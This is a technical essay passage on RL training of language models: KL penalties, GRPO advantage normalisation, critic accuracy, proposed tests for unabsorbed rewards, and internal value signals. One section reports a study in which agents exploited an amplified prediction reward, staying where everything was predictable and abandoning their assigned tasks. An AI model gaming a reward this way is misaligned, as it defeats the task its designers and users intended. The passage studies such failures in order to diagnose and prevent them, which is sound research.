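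The *drift penalty* discourages the policy from moving too far from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The simplest estimate for a single token is the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the estimate is log 2, or 0.69. This estimate is correct on average but can be negative for individual tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) traces this estimate to InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, and contrasts it with a version from DeepSeekMath that is never negative. In the same example, the DeepSeekMath version gives 0.25/0.5 + log 2 − 1, or 0.19.

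The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss. In PPO, the critic can therefore learn to predict the penalty. If a typical answer drifts from the starting model by a total of 10 and the coefficient is 0.05, the critic should lower its prediction at the start of the answer by 0.5. This adjustment will probably lag at first. Yuan and colleagues note that the penalty is essentially zero when training begins, so a critic pretrained on the starting model has had no drift to learn from.

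When the penalty is in the loss, it isn't part of the return that a baseline estimates. But its effect depends on how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, so it doesn't act like a constant bonus. Suppose the model chooses between two kinds of answer that the reference model produces equally often, and one earns g more reward than the other. With a penalty coefficient β, plain policy-gradient training settles where the penalty balances the reward, at log-odds of g/β for the better kind. For g = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the log-odds are 5, which is a probability of 99.3 per cent.

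This permanent pull can be useful. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO runs with a rare final reward got worse during training without the KL penalty. These runs had no separate reference model, so the penalty limited drift from the policy that had produced the current batch. *ARES* (2025) shows that including the penalty in GRPO's reward adds noise to the comparison between answers, which is a reason to keep it out of the reward.

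An ordinary entropy bonus behaves much like a drift penalty in the loss, so its effect is limited too. In the example with two kinds of answer, the bonus and the penalty have exactly the same effect, because keeping choices varied means staying close to equal odds.

### An entropy term in the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add entropy to the advantage itself, after the baseline. If H is the policy's entropy at a token, their code adds

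min(αH, |A|/κ)

to the token's advantage A. They set κ = 2 throughout, with α = 0.4 for GRPO and 0.1 for PPO. The training step treats the term as a fixed number, so unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, it does not push the policy directly towards more varied choices.

In a GRPO group where half the answers are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. At a token with an entropy of 2, αH is 0.8, which the cap reduces to 0.5, so the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5. The term adds the same amount to right and wrong answers. Like any baseline that is too low, it therefore leaves the average update unchanged but reinforces whatever the model happened to sample. This fits what Cheng and colleagues observed when they tried to encourage exploration. Their models wrote longer answers with more checking, but became less uncertain at the tokens the term favoured.

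In a lopsided group, the cap also changes the average update. If one answer in eight is right, the term can add as much as 1.32 to that answer's advantage but at most 0.19 to each wrong answer's, so rare successes count for more.

No baseline can learn to cancel this term, but it shrinks as the model grows more confident, and the cap makes it zero wherever the ordinary advantage is zero. Cheng and colleagues found that the term faded during training and that their models' test scores improved. Their runs therefore show no lasting error of the kind in Redish's model. Without the cap, the term would be more like the bonuses discussed earlier, which are added after the baseline is subtracted, but it would still depend on entropy.

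### A tiny reward at full strength

More surprisingly, GRPO can turn a tiny reward difference into a large advantage even when the baseline does subtract the reward, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers earn the same, except that one earns an extra 0.01. Under *AutoRule*'s formula, being shorter by 6 would be enough. The group's mean rises by 0.00125, so the favoured answer is 0.00875 above it. The standard deviation is 0.01 × √(⅛ × ⅞), or 0.00331. Dividing by it gives the favoured answer an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38.

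If the extra is 1.0 instead, the mean difference and the standard deviation are both a hundred times larger, so the advantage is still 2.65. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) defines the standard deviation used here, which divides by the number of answers. Software that divides by one fewer would give 2.47. The constant ε hardly reduces the advantage. With ε at one millionth, a common setting, even an extra of 0.00001 gets an advantage of about 2.

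As the model learns to earn the extra more often, the advantages change as follows.

| Answers out of eight that earn the extra | Advantage if earned | Advantage if not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 2.31 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 0 | – | – |

The gap between answers that earn the extra reward and answers that don't stays at 2 or more until every answer earns it. With a well-trained critic, the gap would stay at 0.01.

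The next table shows how this affects learning in a model that chooses between two kinds of answer, one of which earns the extra reward. It gives the average number of updates the model needs to go from choosing that kind half the time to choosing it almost always, with groups of eight and the learning rate of 0.1 used in earlier examples.

| Target probability | Extra of 0.01, mean subtracted only | Extra of 1.0, mean subtracted only | Either extra, with division |
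|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15,000 | 150 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 124,000 | 1,240 | 440 |
| 0.999 | 1,160,000 | 11,600 | 3,900 |

The division also weakens the drift penalty, because it magnifies the extra reward but not the penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.04 in the loss, an extra reward of 0.01 would raise the favoured kind of answer from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent without the division, but to nearly 100 per cent with it.

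When the answers in a group differ only in whether they earn an extra reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels that reward's coefficient. A designer who gives the term a small coefficient expects it to matter little, but in these groups the coefficient has no effect. The signal disappears once every answer earns the extra reward, so this isn't an error floor.

The problem depends on the other rewards in the group. If one of the other seven answers is correct and earns 1, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the extra 0.01 becomes only 0.03 after normalization. Small terms therefore dominate mainly when a prompt is so hard that all the answers fail or so easy that they all succeed.

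### A run that a small reward ruined

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, documents this failure in detail. Wang trained language models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Success earned a reward of 10 and failure 0. At each step the model also had to predict some features of what it would see next, and it received a reward of 0.1 times the improvement in its accuracy since the previous step. These prediction rewards could total at most 0.1 over an episode.

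Early in training, all four attempts in a group often failed, so nearly all the differences between them came from the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. The software also pooled every step of every attempt, up to about 200 samples, before dividing. A value in a pool that size can lie as far as 14 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.5 in a pool of four. Wang varied the coefficient over a tenfold range in three runs. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and all three runs ended with success rates of 0 or 1 per cent.

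In every ALFWorld run that kept the prediction reward with ordinary division, the models learned to stay where everything was predictable. Their predictions became perfect, and they stopped completing tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't simply sit in a dark room.

Removing only the division prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the division caused it. The 4-billion-parameter model then succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time, against 49.5 per cent for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. A run without either the division or the prediction reward reached 52.6 per cent, so the prediction reward itself didn't help.

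The collapsed model stays stuck because every attempt fails, which leaves no difference in task reward to learn from. When Wang removed the division after a collapse and continued training, success stayed at zero. The collapsed state looks like addiction, but a persistent error doesn't maintain it, because once predictions are perfect, accuracy can't improve and the prediction reward is zero.

The evidence is limited because Wang is a single independent researcher, many of the comparisons rest on one run each, and training was about a quarter of the usual length. Amplification alone also doesn't explain the locked state. A control with random rewards of the same variability cut success to 23.4 per cent but didn't produce that state, presumably because the model couldn't learn to earn random rewards.

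Moving the signal out of the reward did not always make it safe. Wang also trained models to predict the next observation through a separate loss term, which no baseline affects. At 4 billion parameters this did no harm, though training on meaningless text worked at least as well. At 8 billion, two of three runs with the term at full weight ended with no successes. Halving the term's weight prevented the collapse in a run from one of the same starting conditions, whereas reducing the prediction reward's coefficient had made no difference.

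### Changing the normalisation

The simplest remedy is to drop the division. Another is to divide by the spread of the whole batch, as in REINFORCE++. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes that method as using a global baseline with further normalisation. With this batch-wide division, a small extra reward stays small as long as some prompts in the batch have both right and wrong answers. If every answer in the batch failed, the extra reward would grow to full strength again.

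A third approach normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. *GDPO* (2026) introduced it for a different reason. GRPO adds up the rewards before normalising, so a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format get the same advantage if both earn 1 in total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this holds for any answers with equal totals. Separate normalisation can give such answers different advantages. *GDPO* reports that it also prevented a training collapse that occurred with GRPO on mathematics.

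*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out another drawback of adding the rewards first. Rewards that tend to offset each other shrink the shared standard deviation. If each correct answer gets 1 but loses 0.99 for its extra length, the totals for correct and incorrect answers differ by only 0.01, and GRPO scales that difference up to the same size as a large one.

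But separate normalisation can make a minor reward too strong. The table gives the gap between an answer that earns an extra 0.01 and a wrong answer that doesn't, when one answer in eight earns the extra reward.

| Method | All eight answers wrong | One other answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.02 | 0.03 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 3.02 | 3.02 |
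| Each reward normalised separately, then multiplied by a weight of 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With separate normalisation, the extra reward matters as much as correctness in every mixed group, not only in the uniform ones. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, corrects this by applying the weights after normalising, so the designer's coefficient takes effect again. Both *GDPO* and *Decomposer* finish by normalising over the batch, so a batch in which every other reward was constant could still inflate the minor one.

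Wang tested separate normalisation with the prediction reward's contribution limited to its small coefficient. Training didn't collapse, but two runs reached only 31.2 and 42.2 per cent success, below the comparable runs without the prediction reward. The evidence favours dropping the division when a small, dense reward is used alongside a rare large one, but there is a stronger case for separate normalisation when several rewards are meant to matter about equally.

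### How well do critics predict?

A critic avoids GRPO's scaling problem only if its predictions are good. The usual measure is *explained variance*,

1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R)

where R is the return. A perfect critic scores 1, and a constant prediction scores 0.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9 in carefully tuned PPO runs on mathematics. To check the critics more directly, they had the model write 256 continuations from each of many points in the middle of answers, and took the share that succeeded as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only 65 per cent. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of an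 answer.

These results are compatible, because a critic can score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half the problems 95 per cent of the time and the rest 5 per cent of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 throughout every easy problem and 0.05 throughout every hard one has an explained variance of 0.81. It will still predict 0.95 after the model has made a fatal mistake on an easy problem. In those states its average error is close to −0.95, so it has not absorbed the checker's reward there, despite its high overall score.

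When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with averages over fresh continuations, changing nothing else, the trained models scored higher. The critic's errors had therefore been lowering scores, even though baseline errors average out in theory.

Better training removes some of the errors. *VAPO* builds on the fixes of Yuan and colleagues, who pretrained the critic and used λ = 1 for its targets. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006, in the target for a token 100 steps earlier. The full *VAPO* method scored 60 on the 2024 problems of a mathematics competition, compared with 50 for DAPO, a strong critic-free method. It scored 11 without critic pretraining and 33 without the separate λ for the critic. These large drops show that much of PPO's earlier trouble with long answers came from how engineers had set up the critic.

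Errors early in training may also fade without a redesign. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the critic did worse than a constant prediction for about the first 150 steps on the puzzle game Sokoban. They proposed using the critic only when its explained variance in the current batch was positive, and the group's average otherwise. The best success rate on Sokoban with this method was 60 per cent, compared with 31 for PPO and 16 for GRPO. The method used the critic more often as training went on, except on FrozenLake, where the critic got worse again after about 80 steps. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained models to use tools, explained variance on new data rose from 0.52 to 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.48 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

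Other errors persist after long training. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze the policy to keep the correct values fixed, then trained critics until they stopped improving. They trained ten critics at each size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between runs at every size.

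Shan and colleagues suggest that a critic can't do enough computation if it must answer in one step. Deciding whether half a proof will work out may require reasoning through the rest, and according to complexity theory, there are probably value functions that no network of fixed depth can compute. That theory concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that ordinary mathematics has this difficulty. Their experiment is stronger evidence, though a shortage of suitable training data could also make a critic's accuracy plateau. Accuracy improved more reliably with size when the critic wrote out its reasoning before giving a number, so at least part of the error came from the critic's design.

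A reward can also escape the baseline because the critic lacks information. *Le Critique* (2026) compared ordinary critics with *privileged* ones, which receive extra information during training. The privileged critics explained more of the variance in every environment, with the largest gain on Sudoku.

The newest measurements, from October 2026, are the least favourable to ordinary critics. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic's predictions moved in the same direction as the chance of success between two points in an answer. They used 128 continuations at each of nine points and five stages of training. An ordinary PPO critic's predictions moved in the right direction 50.3 per cent of the time at the first stage and 45.9 per cent at the last. In one answer, a false claim cut the chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

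Some of this is measurement noise, since many steps barely change the chance of success and even an estimate from 128 continuations can have the wrong sign. But restricting the test to clearer changes didn't help much: with a frozen policy, an ordinary critic scored 51.2 per cent on them. Wang and colleagues designed a critic that adds up a small adjustment for each token instead of predicting every value afresh, and it scored 53.9 per cent, still close to chance. Yet in full training the new critic raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 37.5 to 45.9. At the later stages, its advantages also had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the ordinary critic's.

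So ordinary critics often fail to absorb even the main reward in the middle of an answer. These errors differ from Redish's error floor because they are bounded and changes to the critic reduce them. It is harder to tell from these measurements whether critics fail more on some reward channels than on others, because explained variance combines all the channels. If correctness adds 1 to the reward on half the answers and a format bonus independently adds 0.1 on half, the bonus accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance. A critic could miss the bonus completely and its explained variance would fall by only about 0.01. If the critic were wrong about the bonus by the same amount on every answer, its explained variance would not fall at all, because a constant error has no variance.

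## How could an unabsorbed reward be detected?

A critic can have a high explained variance and still miss a small reward completely. A more direct measure is the *per-channel residual*, the average prediction error in the situations where one particular reward channel can pay. An absorbed reward has a residual of zero. To measure it, an investigator would:

1. Log every reward channel separately.
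2. Freeze the policy.
3. Train the critic until its predictions stop improving on episodes outside its training data.
4. Average the errors over fresh episodes, in every situation where the channel can pay.

This procedure is a proposal. Researchers have carried out parts of it, but no one appears to have published the whole test.

### From logs to residuals

Separate logs are useful even without a critic. *SAW* (2026), which adjusts the weights of several rewards during training, plots correctness and format separately for a model trained with GRPO. Correctness levels off quickly while format keeps changing. But these curves show only how much reward arrives, and a residual also requires a prediction for each channel. The critic can supply one if it has a separate output, or *head*, for each channel k. The error is then

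δ_k = r_k + γV_k(s′) − V_k(s)

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) already computes this error for every reward component to handle conflicts between objectives. An engineer with such a critic could log these errors with almost no extra work.

The log should also include the error that the update actually used. In an ordinary critic this equals the error computed from the rewards, but under Redish's rule the two can differ. After 1,000 receipts the drug's value is 3.4, so subtracting it from a reward of 1.025 gives an error of about −2.4, but the error that trains the critic is still +0.025. Someone who recomputed the error from the rewards alone would expect the critic's prediction to fall and couldn't tell why it doesn't.

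Freezing the policy matters because the correct values depend on what it does. Some training runs already include a period like this. When Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, they first updated only the critic, using samples from the current policy. Pan and colleagues trained a critic alone for 200 steps before they began training the policy. The residual test would extend this period until the critic stopped improving.

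The test needs fresh episodes because a large critic can memorise the outcomes it trained on, so its errors on those episodes would be smaller than its errors on new ones. For a format bonus, the situations to count are all finished answers, including badly formatted ones. If a channel can give a reward in only one episode in a hundred, collecting 3,000 useful episodes will take about 300,000 attempts, unless the investigator starts episodes just before the situation arises.

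When a reward comes only at the end, the simplest check is to subtract the prediction from the final return. With γ = 1, this difference equals the sum of the remaining one-step errors. A difference of 0.05 could come from one error of 0.05 or fifty errors of 0.001, and looking at the one-step errors distinguishes the two cases. Comparing the prediction with the return is still useful because a critic with a capped range can have one-step errors of zero while its values are wrong.

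### Slow, noisy or stuck?

A critic that is merely slow will improve with more training. For example, *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to operate a computer terminal, sets a clipping threshold of 0.2 for the critic. This limits how far a prediction can usefully move in one round, so a prediction that starts 2 too low needs about ten rounds to catch up. The investigator can keep doubling the amount of training and measure the residual each time. Residuals of 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 would indicate that the critic is slow, whereas 0.20, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.11 would suggest that it is stuck.

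Both the test rewards and the critic's values are noisy. The noise in the rewards averages out over more test episodes, but a larger test can't remove an error that the critic had when training stopped. If the critic is a table with learning rate η and the reward has a standard deviation of 1, each value fluctuates around the correct one during training with a standard deviation of √(η/(2 − η)). At η = 0.1 that is 0.23, far more than a residual of 0.05. Lowering η to 0.0002 at the end of training reduces it to 0.01. Averaging the critic's predictions over many late checkpoints also helps.

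Training runs can also differ. Shan and colleagues' ten critics at each size varied widely, so a residual in one critic may be weak evidence about the reward channel. If the residuals of ten critics average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average is about 0.016. The average is then about three standard errors above zero, which is good evidence that the problem recurs.

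Once the residual stops shrinking, the investigator can change the critic's size, inputs and training method one at a time. If any of these changes removes the residual, the failure was not permanent, but if none does, that doesn't prove every critic would fail. The code provides stronger evidence because it shows whether the critic's target includes the signal and whether the target rises with the critic's own prediction.

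A critic's errors can also average zero when it can't distinguish situations with different rewards. In the two identical-looking rooms described earlier, the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel if the investigator pools the rooms. To detect this, the investigator can train a second network to predict the critic's errors from information the critic doesn't have. If the second network succeeds on fresh episodes, the errors are not just chance, because it could not predict errors caused by a truly random reward.

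Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, describe a confused critic of this sort. They estimated the true chance of success at points within mathematical answers by sampling many continuations. The chance often jumped from one point to another while the critic's prediction stayed nearly flat. They found the same problem in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent has to avoid holes on its way to a goal. In that game, they could compare the critic's predictions with the true values. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training setup, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

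Part of their explanation concerns the training loss. The critic has the same target, the final reward R, at every position in an answer. If v_t is its prediction at position t and v̄ is the average of its predictions, then

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within an answer, but the loss as a whole is still lower for the correct values than for flat predictions. Suppose an answer has an even chance of success at first, and a key step then changes the chance to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. A critic that always predicts 0.5 incurs no penalty for variation, and its average squared error is 0.25. A critic with the correct values incurs a penalty of 0.04, but its average squared error is 0.17.

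Flattening comes from how the network learns, and a different training method can reduce it. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so training on them changes the network in similar ways. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer, its squared error within answers fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at points 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, respectively.

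### How many episodes does the test need?

If the errors have a standard deviation σ, the number of independent episodes that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a mean residual μ at the 5 per cent significance level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/μ²

For σ = 1 and μ = 0.05, that is about 3,100. Halving the residual quadruples the number. The table shows why separate heads help so much with small rewards. In the table's example, correctness adds 1 to half of the answers, and a format bonus independently adds 0.1 to half of them.

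| Error measured | Standard deviation | Residual to detect | Independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General example | 1 | 0.05 | 3,100 |
| General example, smaller residual | 1 | 0.025 | 12,600 |
| Correctness alone | 0.5 | 0.05 | 785 |
| Format bonus alone | 0.05 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Correctness and format together | 0.5 | 0.01 | 19,800 |

Measuring the format bonus through the combined error takes about a hundred times as many episodes, because the random variation in the correctness reward is much larger than the residual.

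The episodes must be independent. The tokens of one answer share a final reward, so 1,000 tokens are not 1,000 independent tests. Answers to the same prompt also tend to have similar errors. With eight answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the investigator needs 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as many answers, or about 9,700 instead of 3,100. The investigator can avoid overstating the evidence by averaging the errors within each prompt before comparing prompts.

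Testing many channels in many situations will also produce false alarms. With fifty tests at the 5 per cent level, two or three absorbed rewards would appear unabsorbed by chance. Lowering the threshold for each test to 0.1 per cent fixes this but raises the number of episodes needed from 3,100 to about 6,800.

Failing to find a residual doesn't show that the critic has absorbed the reward. The investigator should decide in advance what size of residual would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. With 3,100 episodes and a standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent interval extends about 0.035 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.00 would rule out a residual of 0.05 but not one of 0.025.

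### Separate critics for separate rewards

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues came closest to running the residual test. They gave the critic one head per reward component and another for soft actor-critic's entropy bonus. They proved that when the total reward is a weighted sum of components, the correct total value is the same weighted sum of the component values. The policy can therefore train on the total while an engineer inspects the parts. A simple version of this design performed worse than a single-headed critic, but a modified version matched it across eight control tasks.

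MacGlashan and colleagues then compared each component's predicted returns with its actual returns in Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent must land a spacecraft. Most of the predictions were accurate, but the one for the landing reward was wrong near the end of the episode. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime, so the critic had no information about how soon the reward would come. When they added an input that tracked the time since the craft had stopped moving, the predictions improved markedly.

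The critic's value estimates were wrong, and the per-channel comparison revealed the error and suggested a fix. But this was a demonstration on a game the agent eventually learned to play well anyway, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. A residual also doesn't measure how much a channel affects behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues measured that separately, by removing one channel's value and checking how much the direction of the policy update changed. A reward that is large but nearly the same for every action has little influence on that direction.

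Separate heads can also change the result they are meant to measure. Liang and colleagues found that a single head for several image rewards led to slow progress because the rewards differed in scale, so they gave each reward its own head. A separate head may therefore predict a small reward well even though the original critic ignores it. In that case, a critic can absorb the reward, but the original one has failed to. To find out which channels the original critic tracks, the investigator could fit its predictions as a weighted sum of the heads' predictions. A weight near 1 would mean that the critic tracks the channel, and a weight near 0 would mean that it ignores it. This works only if the heads' predictions don't all rise and fall together.

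Explained variance can't answer these questions, although it is a reasonable summary of a critic's overall quality. In *Knowing When to Ask*, the proposed method overtook a standard PPO method at about the time its critic's explained variance first passed 0.60, for both model sizes. Pan and colleagues show what the number measures by rewriting it as

(variance of the true values − variance of the critic's errors) / variance of the returns

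The critic's error here is the difference between its prediction and the true value. A constant error has no variance, so the method could keep using a critic that was 0.3 too low everywhere. Such an error does little harm to the policy, but the variance doesn't reveal it and is therefore useless as a test of absorption.

Computing explained variance separately for each head would fix the problem of small channels, because a head that ignored the format bonus would score 0. The investigator would still need the mean residual to catch constant errors. The direction test that Wang and colleagues ran on critics with a frozen policy also misses constant errors, because they cancel when one prediction is subtracted from another.

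### Blocking, dose and growth tests for a critic

The animal experiments with cocaine and nicotine suggest further tests. These are easier to run on a critic than on a rat, because an engineer can change the critic's inputs and rewards and read its values directly. Each test starts from a trained critic and a frozen policy. The channel should deliver its reward every time, because if the reward sometimes fails to arrive, the value can settle at a finite level and look normal even under Redish's rule.

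In a *growth test*, the engineer keeps the reward constant and continues training the critic. The value stays level if the critic has absorbed the reward and keeps rising if it has not. With an error floor of 0.025 and η = 0.1, the rise would be 2.5 over 1,000 visits. The test needs a second run with the channel switched off as a control, because a critic's values can also diverge without any reward. A cap on the critic's range could mask the growth.

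In a *dose-reduction test*, the engineer halves the channel's reward and continues training. Suppose 80 per cent of answers earn a format bonus of 0.1, so the bonus adds 0.08 to the value at the start of an answer. Halving the bonus should lower that value by 0.04. The engineer can compare the critic's predictions for the same text before and after the change, so random differences between answers don't matter. A copy of the critic that continues training on the full bonus would show how much the predictions drift without the change.

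The direction of the change in value helps identify the cause. An error floor like Redish's would make the value rise. A critic that learns only from positive errors would leave it unchanged, and so would a critic with a cap of 10 if the return fell from 30 to 15.

In a *blocking test*, the engineer gives the critic a new cue that the policy doesn't see. The cue is *redundant* if it adds no information, because it is on in every situation where the critic's other inputs already indicate a possible reward. If the critic has absorbed the reward, its average error is zero, so the cue gains no value. In a linear critic with an error floor, the cue would keep gaining value on every visit. In a deep network, a new input may gain some influence by accident, so the engineer should also add a control cue that comes on at random.

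An *informative* cue, by contrast, supplies information the critic lacks. In the two-room example, the critic values both rooms at 0.5. If a new cue comes on only in the rewarded room, the cue's value rises to 1, the value the rooms share falls to 0, and the errors disappear. A redundant cue, on in both rooms, would gain no value on average because the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. Using both cues therefore distinguishes a confused critic from an error floor.

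| Test | Absorbed reward | Confused critic | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error used in the update | Zero | Positive in some situations, negative in others | Positive whenever the channel pays |
| Redundant cue | Gains no value | Gains no value | Keeps gaining value |
| Informative cue | Gains no value | Gains value, then stops | Keeps gaining value |
| Halving the channel | Value falls to the new correct level | Value falls, but from one wrong level to another | Value rises |
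| Constant reward, more training | Value stays at the correct level | Value stays at a wrong level | Value keeps rising |

None of these tests would detect a signal that an algorithm adds after subtracting the baseline, because that signal never reaches the critic.

The redundant-cue, dose-reduction and growth tests are proposals that no one appears to have run on a trained critic in this form. Several teams have in effect run the informative-cue test, and the added input helped each time, as the table predicts for a confused critic. The inputs were the remaining time in Pardo and colleagues' experiments, the delay after landing, and the identity of the task variant in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

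The tests also need checking. An engineer could build an error floor of known size into one channel and see whether the tests detect it. Pan and colleagues did something similar when they added random noise to a trained critic's predictions in FrozenLake, and the agent's performance got steadily worse as the noise increased.

### Training without a critic

The residual test tells us little about GRPO's baseline at the prompt, where every reward would pass automatically. Two other measurements are more useful.

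An engineer can measure a channel's effect on the advantages by computing each group's advantages with and without the channel and logging the average size of the difference. This log would immediately reveal a tiny reward acting at full strength. *GDPO* uses a related check, counting how many different advantage values each method produces. The count shows when normalisation has given different combinations of rewards the same advantage, but not how strongly any one reward acts.

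This log is still needed when rewards are normalised separately. Unless every answer in a group earns the same reward, the small constant ε hardly changes the advantages, so a single badly formatted answer in a group of eight still gets a large negative advantage. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* nevertheless describes ε as stabilising a reward that is nearly constant within a group.

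The other measurement estimates each channel's value partway through an answer, where GRPO has no value function. An engineer can save one version of the model, sample answers from it, and train a separate critic for each channel on those answers. Sampling continuations from many points is more direct but takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used about 5.9 million continuations to evaluate critics on only 64 prompts, at five stages of training and for two methods. They scored the continuations only for correctness. Scoring them for format and length as well would have taken little extra compute and given the true value of each channel at each point.

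To see whether an entropy term in the advantage or a penalty in the loss fades, the engineer only needs to log its size over time.

### Value signals inside language models

A language model might also contain its own estimate of how well things are going, separate from any critic. If researchers could read a prediction error from the model's internal activity, they might not need to train extra critics. Several studies have found such signals, but none measures whether a model has absorbed a reward from its training.

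In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a simple game within a single prompt. In each of 30 rounds, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared these features with the prediction errors of a standard learning algorithm fitted to the model's choices. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors. Switching it off made the model play worse, while switching off a poorly matching feature did not make the model's choices less like the algorithm's.

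This is good evidence that the model uses something like a prediction error while it reads a prompt. But the model's weights didn't change during the game, and the rewards were just words in the text. The feature therefore can't show how training dealt with a format bonus or a length penalty. Demircan and colleagues also found similar error signals when the model predicted steps through a network of places with no rewards, so a feature that behaves like a prediction error may have nothing to do with reward.

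In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for individual neurons that carry such signals. They report "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity follows changes in the chance of success. Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75 per cent to an average of 20 per cent, whereas silencing random neurons had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues caution that some of these neurons may matter because their activity is unusually large rather than because they carry value. The value neurons also predicted success only slightly better than the length of the question did, with average scores of 0.67 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

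The name "dopamine neurons" is misleading here. The neurons may show whether a paragraph raised or lowered the chance of success, but they can't reveal a value function that is permanently wrong. Xu and colleagues defined the prediction error as the change in the chance of success from before a paragraph to after it, and estimated each chance by sampling continuations. With γ = 1, changes in the true chance average to zero over everything the model might write, whatever its critic has learned.

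*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) is the most relevant study for training rewards. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activity before and after the point in a text where it met a hidden requirement, and found a direction in that activity which also tracked the model's confidence in mathematics and code. They then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. The preferred word scored highest along this direction in 21 per cent of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36 per cent afterwards. Models trained this way wrote fewer comments when told to use the preferred word in code, as they did when the researchers directly increased activity along the direction.

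So training can raise the internal value of a rewarded behaviour, and this change can also affect unrelated tasks. A growth test could track this signal through training, but the training method had no critic. The signal is also a cosine similarity, which has no units of reward and can't exceed 1, so it would have to level off even if the underlying value kept growing. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their direction may include features specific to the game they used to find it.

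Finding such a signal after training also does not show that training created it. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* presents evidence that training in a neutral maze uses the base model's existing representation of how well things are going.

The methods behind these studies could still help explain a residual once the direct test has found one. Researchers could train a small network to predict the critic's errors for one channel from the critic's internal activity. If the network succeeded on answers it had not been trained on, the critic would already have the information it needed, so adding more inputs would be the wrong fix.
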